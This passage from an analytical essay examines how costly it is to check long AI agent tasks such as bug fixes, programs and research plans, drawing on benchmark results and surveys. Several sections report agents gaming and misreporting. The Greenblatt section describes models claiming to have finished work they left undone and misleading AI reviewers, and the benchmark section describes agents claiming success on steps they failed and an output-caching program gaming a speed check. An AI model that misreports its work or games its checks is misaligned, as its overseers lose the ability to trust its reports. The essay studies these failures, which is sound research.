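Long tasks are often open-ended too, so difficulties that come from openness can be mistaken for effects of length. One of Zeng and colleagues' tasks is long but not open-ended. The agent writes a tool in C that computes the results of Ethereum blockchain transactions, then updates it through 14 versions of Ethereum's rules. The grading programs contain 33,511 test cases for these versions, drawn largely from Ethereum's public test collections. Three of 36 attempts passed everything, each after the agent had worked for 6.4 to 7.5 hours. Labelling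 another attempt requires computation but almost no human time.

Suppose an agent writes a one-page memo advising a company to license its new database instead of giving it away. A manager can read the memo in two minutes, but checking it requires gathering facts about customers and competitors and considering options that the memo leaves out. Waiting a year helps only partly, because the company won't see how the option it rejected would have turned out.

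Making a task longer mainly makes it more expensive to check, because someone has to run or read more. How open-ended the task is affects whether a trustworthy check is available.

### A bug fix, a program and a research project

The table compares a 30-minute bug fix, a 40-hour program and the six-month research project, for which the agent writes the plan and a research group carries it out. M marks a figure or failure measured on similar work, S a figure scaled from a measurement on other work, and A an assumption.

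| Task | Source of the label | Human work per label | Delay | Coverage | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Hidden tests | 36 seconds (A) | Minutes (A) | 39% of tasks in one sample (M) | About half of passing patches are unfit to merge (M) |
| Bug fix | Later outcome | 6 minutes (A) | 1 month (A) | Fixes that people use (A) | Users don't notice some faults (A) |
| Bug fix | Expert review | 8 minutes (S) | 1 day (A) | Nearly all (A) | Rejects about a third of good patches (M) |
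| Bug fix | AI-assisted review | 3 minutes (S) | 1 day (A) | Nearly all (A) | Repeats the grader's errors (M) |
| Program | Hidden tests | 24 minutes (A) | Hours (A) | Programs with a clear specification (A) | Miss whole categories of fault (M) |
| Program | Later outcome | 1 hour (A) | 1 year (A) | Programs that people use (A) | Engineers quietly repair the program (A) |
| Program | Expert review | 11 hours (S) | 2 weeks (A) | Nearly all (A) | Misses faults in code nobody read (A) |
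| Program | AI-assisted review | 3.6 hours (S) | 1 week (A) | Nearly all (A) | Approves programs with serious faults (M) |
| Research project | Hidden tests | None possible | None | Only parts, such as the budget (A) | Can't judge the research question (A) |
| Research project | Later outcome | 1,040 hours (A) | 6 months | Projects that somebody runs (A) | Luck decides some results (A) |
| Research project | Expert opinion of the plan | 8 hours (A) | 2 weeks (A) | Fields with willing experts (A) | Barely predicts the finished result (M) |
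| Research project | AI-assisted opinion | 2.7 hours (S) | 1 week (A) | Fields with willing experts (A) | Judges were wrong 42% of the time after a debate (M) |

The 39% is the share of OpenAI's sample whose tests the annotators did not flag as likely to reject valid solutions. For hidden tests, the table assumes that writing them takes one hour for the bug fix and 40 hours for the program, and that the agent attempts each task 100 times. It also assumes that expert review of the fix and the program takes the same share of the working time as in GDPval. In AI-assisted review, an AI evaluator looks at everything and a person reviews a third of it. A third is roughly the share that GPT-5.5's error rates would imply for computer recordings if a tenth of them showed failures. The project takes one researcher 26 weeks of full-time work.

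The evidence for the failures is stronger than the evidence for the estimated hours. GDPval's tasks took professionals about seven hours on average, so applying its ratio to a 40-hour program is a guess, and combinations of faults could make the true figure higher.

At $100 an hour, a developer with $1 million a year can buy 10,000 hours of human work, enough for the following numbers of labels.

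| Source of the label | Bug fix | Program | Research project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| Later outcome | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Expert review or opinion | 74,000 | 930 | 1,250 |
| AI-assisted review or opinion | 220,000 | 2,800 | 3,800 |

Hidden tests supply one-fortieth as many labels for the program as for the fix, and none for longer tasks. Ten outcomes a year is far too few to train on, even without the delays calculated earlier. If the group would have run the projects anyway, recording an outcome might take only an hour, and the supply of labels would be limited by how many projects the group can run.

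Opinions of the research plan are poor substitutes for outcomes, though they seem to cost less than reviews of the program because a plan is short. In Si and colleagues' study, early opinions correlated with later scores at 0.16 at best. By the r² rule for combining cheap scores with strong labels, even unlimited opinions would reduce the number of outcomes a developer needs to estimate an agent's success rate by only 2.6%. The correlation is uncertain, but even at 0.5 the reduction would be only 25%.

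### Dividing a long task into stages

A developer might make labels for a long task cheaper by splitting it into short tasks and checking each one. Multi-Step SWE does this for programming. It has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one program, and every step has its own verifier. The agent gets two to four hours per step, or 10 to 60 hours per task, and starts each step with the code it had at the end of the previous one. In one task, it writes an interpreter for Lua 5.1, then updates it version by version to 5.5.

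Nine models each attempted every task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed the whole task in only 18.5% of its attempts. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not completed by any model.

Stage labels would help a great deal in training. Grok 4.7, the weakest model, completed 1.4% of its attempts. If the developer rewarded only finished tasks, most groups of eight attempts would earn only rewards of 0, and the update rule from the opening example would not change the model for those groups. But Grok passed 13.9% of the steps, or about one per attempt, so a developer who used stage labels to reward steps would have some successes to reinforce.

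The verifiers were also much more informative than the agents' own reports. Agents claimed completion without naming any shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. Such a claim therefore multiplies the odds of success by only 1.4, which lowers the probability of failure from 65%, the rate for all steps, to 57%.

These labels cost little per attempt but took skilled work to set up. Zeng and colleagues based each verifier on an existing source, such as a language manual, a project's release notes or the behaviour of the original program. Engineers with at least five years' experience reviewed every task twice. The team also attacked its own verifiers. In one test of encryption speed, a program that stored and reused earlier outputs appeared to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The team then changed the inputs on every timed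 run.

Stage checks can miss poor design because the verifiers mostly test a program's external behavior. An agent can therefore pass a step with tangled code that makes the next step harder. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Some of this difference must come from differences in task difficulty rather than from faults carried over from earlier steps. Zeng and colleagues plan to separate the two effects by starting agents from correct code at each step.

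Errors in the stage labels also add up. If each of eight verifiers is independently wrong 5% of the time, at least one will be wrong in 34% of attempts. Lowering that figure to 5% would require each verifier to be wrong only 0.6% of the time. A developer who wants a trustworthy label for the whole task therefore needs more accurate checks at each stage than for a single short task.

The more basic difficulty with the research project is that its stages aren't known in advance. Zeng and colleagues knew the right stages because real projects had already gone through them, but a research group doesn't know what its third month should contain until it sees the results of the second. It could still check the literature review, the pilot study and the analysis separately, but each check would be a surrogate outcome, and a project can pass them all while answering a question that wasn't worth asking.

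Rough stage checks can still be useful in training. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped a coding agent partway through each repair task and had an AI judge score the unfinished work against a rubric. When two attempts had different final test results, the rubric scores ranked them in the same order only about 60–65% of the time, against 50% by chance. Yet a model trained on these scores solved 51.6% of new tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on finished attempts and their tests. It also used 52.7% fewer tokens.

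This method saves computing but still needs strong labels. A stronger model wrote the rubrics by comparing earlier attempts at the same tasks, and the final test results of those attempts were already known. A developer would have to collect many finished projects before using the method for the research project.

### An economic model of rising verification costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict that checking will become the main limit on what an economy can gain from AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Their model gives every task two costs:

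cost to automate = H / [K × (A + P)]

cost to verify = w × t / S

H measures the complexity of the task, K is computing power, and A and P are public and private knowledge. In the second formula, w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the true outcome appears, and S is the expert's experience.

Firms automate a task when the cost to automate it is below what they would pay a person. They can afford to check the result when the cost to verify it is below their verification budget, the most that assurance is worth to them. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that meet the first condition minus the share that meet the second. As computing power grows, the cost to automate falls for every task, but no term in the formula for the cost to verify falls, so the gap widens.

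Suppose w is $100 an hour and S is 1. Verifying a bug fix whose effects appear within an hour costs $100. Verifying the research project, whose result appears after 1,040 working hours, costs $104,000. An expert with twice the experience would reduce that to $52,000 at the same wage, but the cost would exceed $104,000 if the expert charged more than twice as much per hour.

Catalini and colleagues expect experience to become scarcer. AI takes over the routine work that gives junior staff experience, while senior staff create training data for their own replacements whenever they record a judgement. They warn that using AI instead of people to check AI's work creates false confidence when the two systems share blind spots. The studies of shared errors between language models support that warning.

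Their formula counts waiting time as work because, they argue, an expert remains answerable for an undetected error until the outcome appears. That may be reasonable for an investor who has backed a company for years, but recording whether a bug fix has held up for a month takes only a few minutes. For a developer collecting labels, delay is a problem mainly because it means training on out-of-date evidence, as the earlier calculations showed.

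The gap also widens partly because of how Catalini and colleagues define verification. Once people can reduce a check to a measurement, such as a unit test, they count it as execution instead of human verification, so much of the progress in checking software would appear as automation. Their verification formula omits computing power because they assume that human time limits checking, which is the point in dispute. They do accept that tools for inspecting AI systems could narrow the gap, and they recommend investing in them.

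*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) suggests a limit to the prediction. It agrees that agents often make work easier to produce without making it equally easy to defend. But where checking is difficult only for lack of tools, the effect should weaken as the tools improve. On this view, the model fits the research project better than the program.

### Scientists' untested hypotheses

Scientific research is already showing some of the strain that the model predicts. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Scientific American) reports from the same survey that 44% saw their main bottleneck move to later stages, such as experiments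 and data collection.

According to Codreanu, 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that on checking still gains five and a quarter hours. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that scientists using ChatGPT asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise.

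The survey doesn't show that testing a hypothesis has become more expensive. If a laboratory can test 50 ideas a year and its scientists go from having 100 ideas a year to 1,000, the share tested falls from 50% to 5% even though each test costs the same. Similarly, when an AI developer's agents produce more plans, people can label a smaller share of them. The survey also relies on scientists' own estimates, and its respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

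Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

### Greenblatt's account of hard-to-check work

If developers can label easy-to-check work far more often than other work, their agents may learn to do it better. Ryan Greenblatt described such a pattern in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). When he used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult projects, they often left parts undone, claimed to have finished and played down the problems. This happened mostly on bigger tasks, on work other than ordinary programming and on work that a program couldn't easily check.

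In one small research project, Opus 4.5 had to reproduce a published result and run further tests. It often skipped substantial parts without reporting the omissions. The skipped parts tended to be the harder ones, where a visible mistake was more likely. When Greenblatt asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it usually answered immediately that it had not.

He suspects training caused this, because graders of hard-to-check tasks rewarded work that looked complete. Separate AI reviewers helped in simple cases, but in harder ones misleading write-ups sometimes convinced them, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs that involved cheating could accomplish less and still get better reviews.

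This is one person's experience with two models, and Greenblatt says his unusual way of using them probably makes such behaviour more common. It can also be hard to tell whether a model is hiding a failure or hasn't noticed it. For tasks as hard to check as his, he gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. He thought the behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

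Zeng and colleagues' results from November give his forecast some support. Claude Opus 5.5 named specific gaps in 68% of the steps it failed and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model exceeded 37%. But these were programming tasks with hidden tests, where he expected faster progress. Both models also still often stopped with plenty of time left.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) extends the concern to the case where AI agents do the research meant to establish that a new AI system is safe. Some of that work will be hard to check, and errors in it could add up to a reassuring but false conclusion, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

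### Whether better AI also makes checking cheaper

The opposing view is that the cost of checking a task should fall along with the cost of doing it, because the same AI systems can do both. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay mostly about the difficulties, accepts that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly. In the author's experience, an AI assistant can be very useful for finding problems quickly when the records of an agent's work are long, but only because the agent has done a lot, not because its work is beyond human understanding.

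Formal mathematics provides the strongest evidence. People needed eleven years to convert the proof of the Kepler conjecture into a form that a computer could check. AI agents under human supervision did the same for a central theorem in quantum complexity theory in 63 days. The two proofs are too different for an exact comparison, but the drop in time is large. Theory also suggests that in debate, a person may need to judge only one step of a long argument.

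Agents can also build better checks for ordinary programs. In Zeng and colleagues' study, failing agents typically tested their code against their own reading of the requirements, so their tests repeated their misunderstandings. Successful agents more often found an independent standard to test against. In a task on encrypted internet connections, Claude Opus 5.5 built an existing set of conformance tests from files on its machine and fixed the faults the tests exposed, which took no human time.

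AI can also reduce expert work in research by filtering what experts see. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system that ran five experiments on each of 50 ideas and flagged 19 for human inspection. Three outside researchers then each reviewed the resulting papers, which meant 57 reviews instead of 150. These counts don't show how many good ideas the filter discarded.

How much time such help can save depends on how the expert spends the hours. Suppose an expert spends 80% of an 11-hour program review searching for faults and 20% judging them. An AI that makes the search ten times faster cuts the review to about three hours. Even an instant search would leave 2.2 hours of judging, so faster searching can shorten the review by at most a factor of five. To shorten it further, the developer would have to trust the AI's judgement as well, and Greenblatt's experience with AI reviewers is a reason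 to be cautious about that.

Most of the evidence for cheaper checking comes from work where something other than an AI's opinion can settle the question, such as a proof kernel, a conformance test or a reference program. For the research project, the experiment settles it. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are still mostly in chemistry and that work with animals is much harder. Automation could cut the 1,040 hours of human work per outcome, but an experiment that follows animals for six months will still take six months to produce a label.
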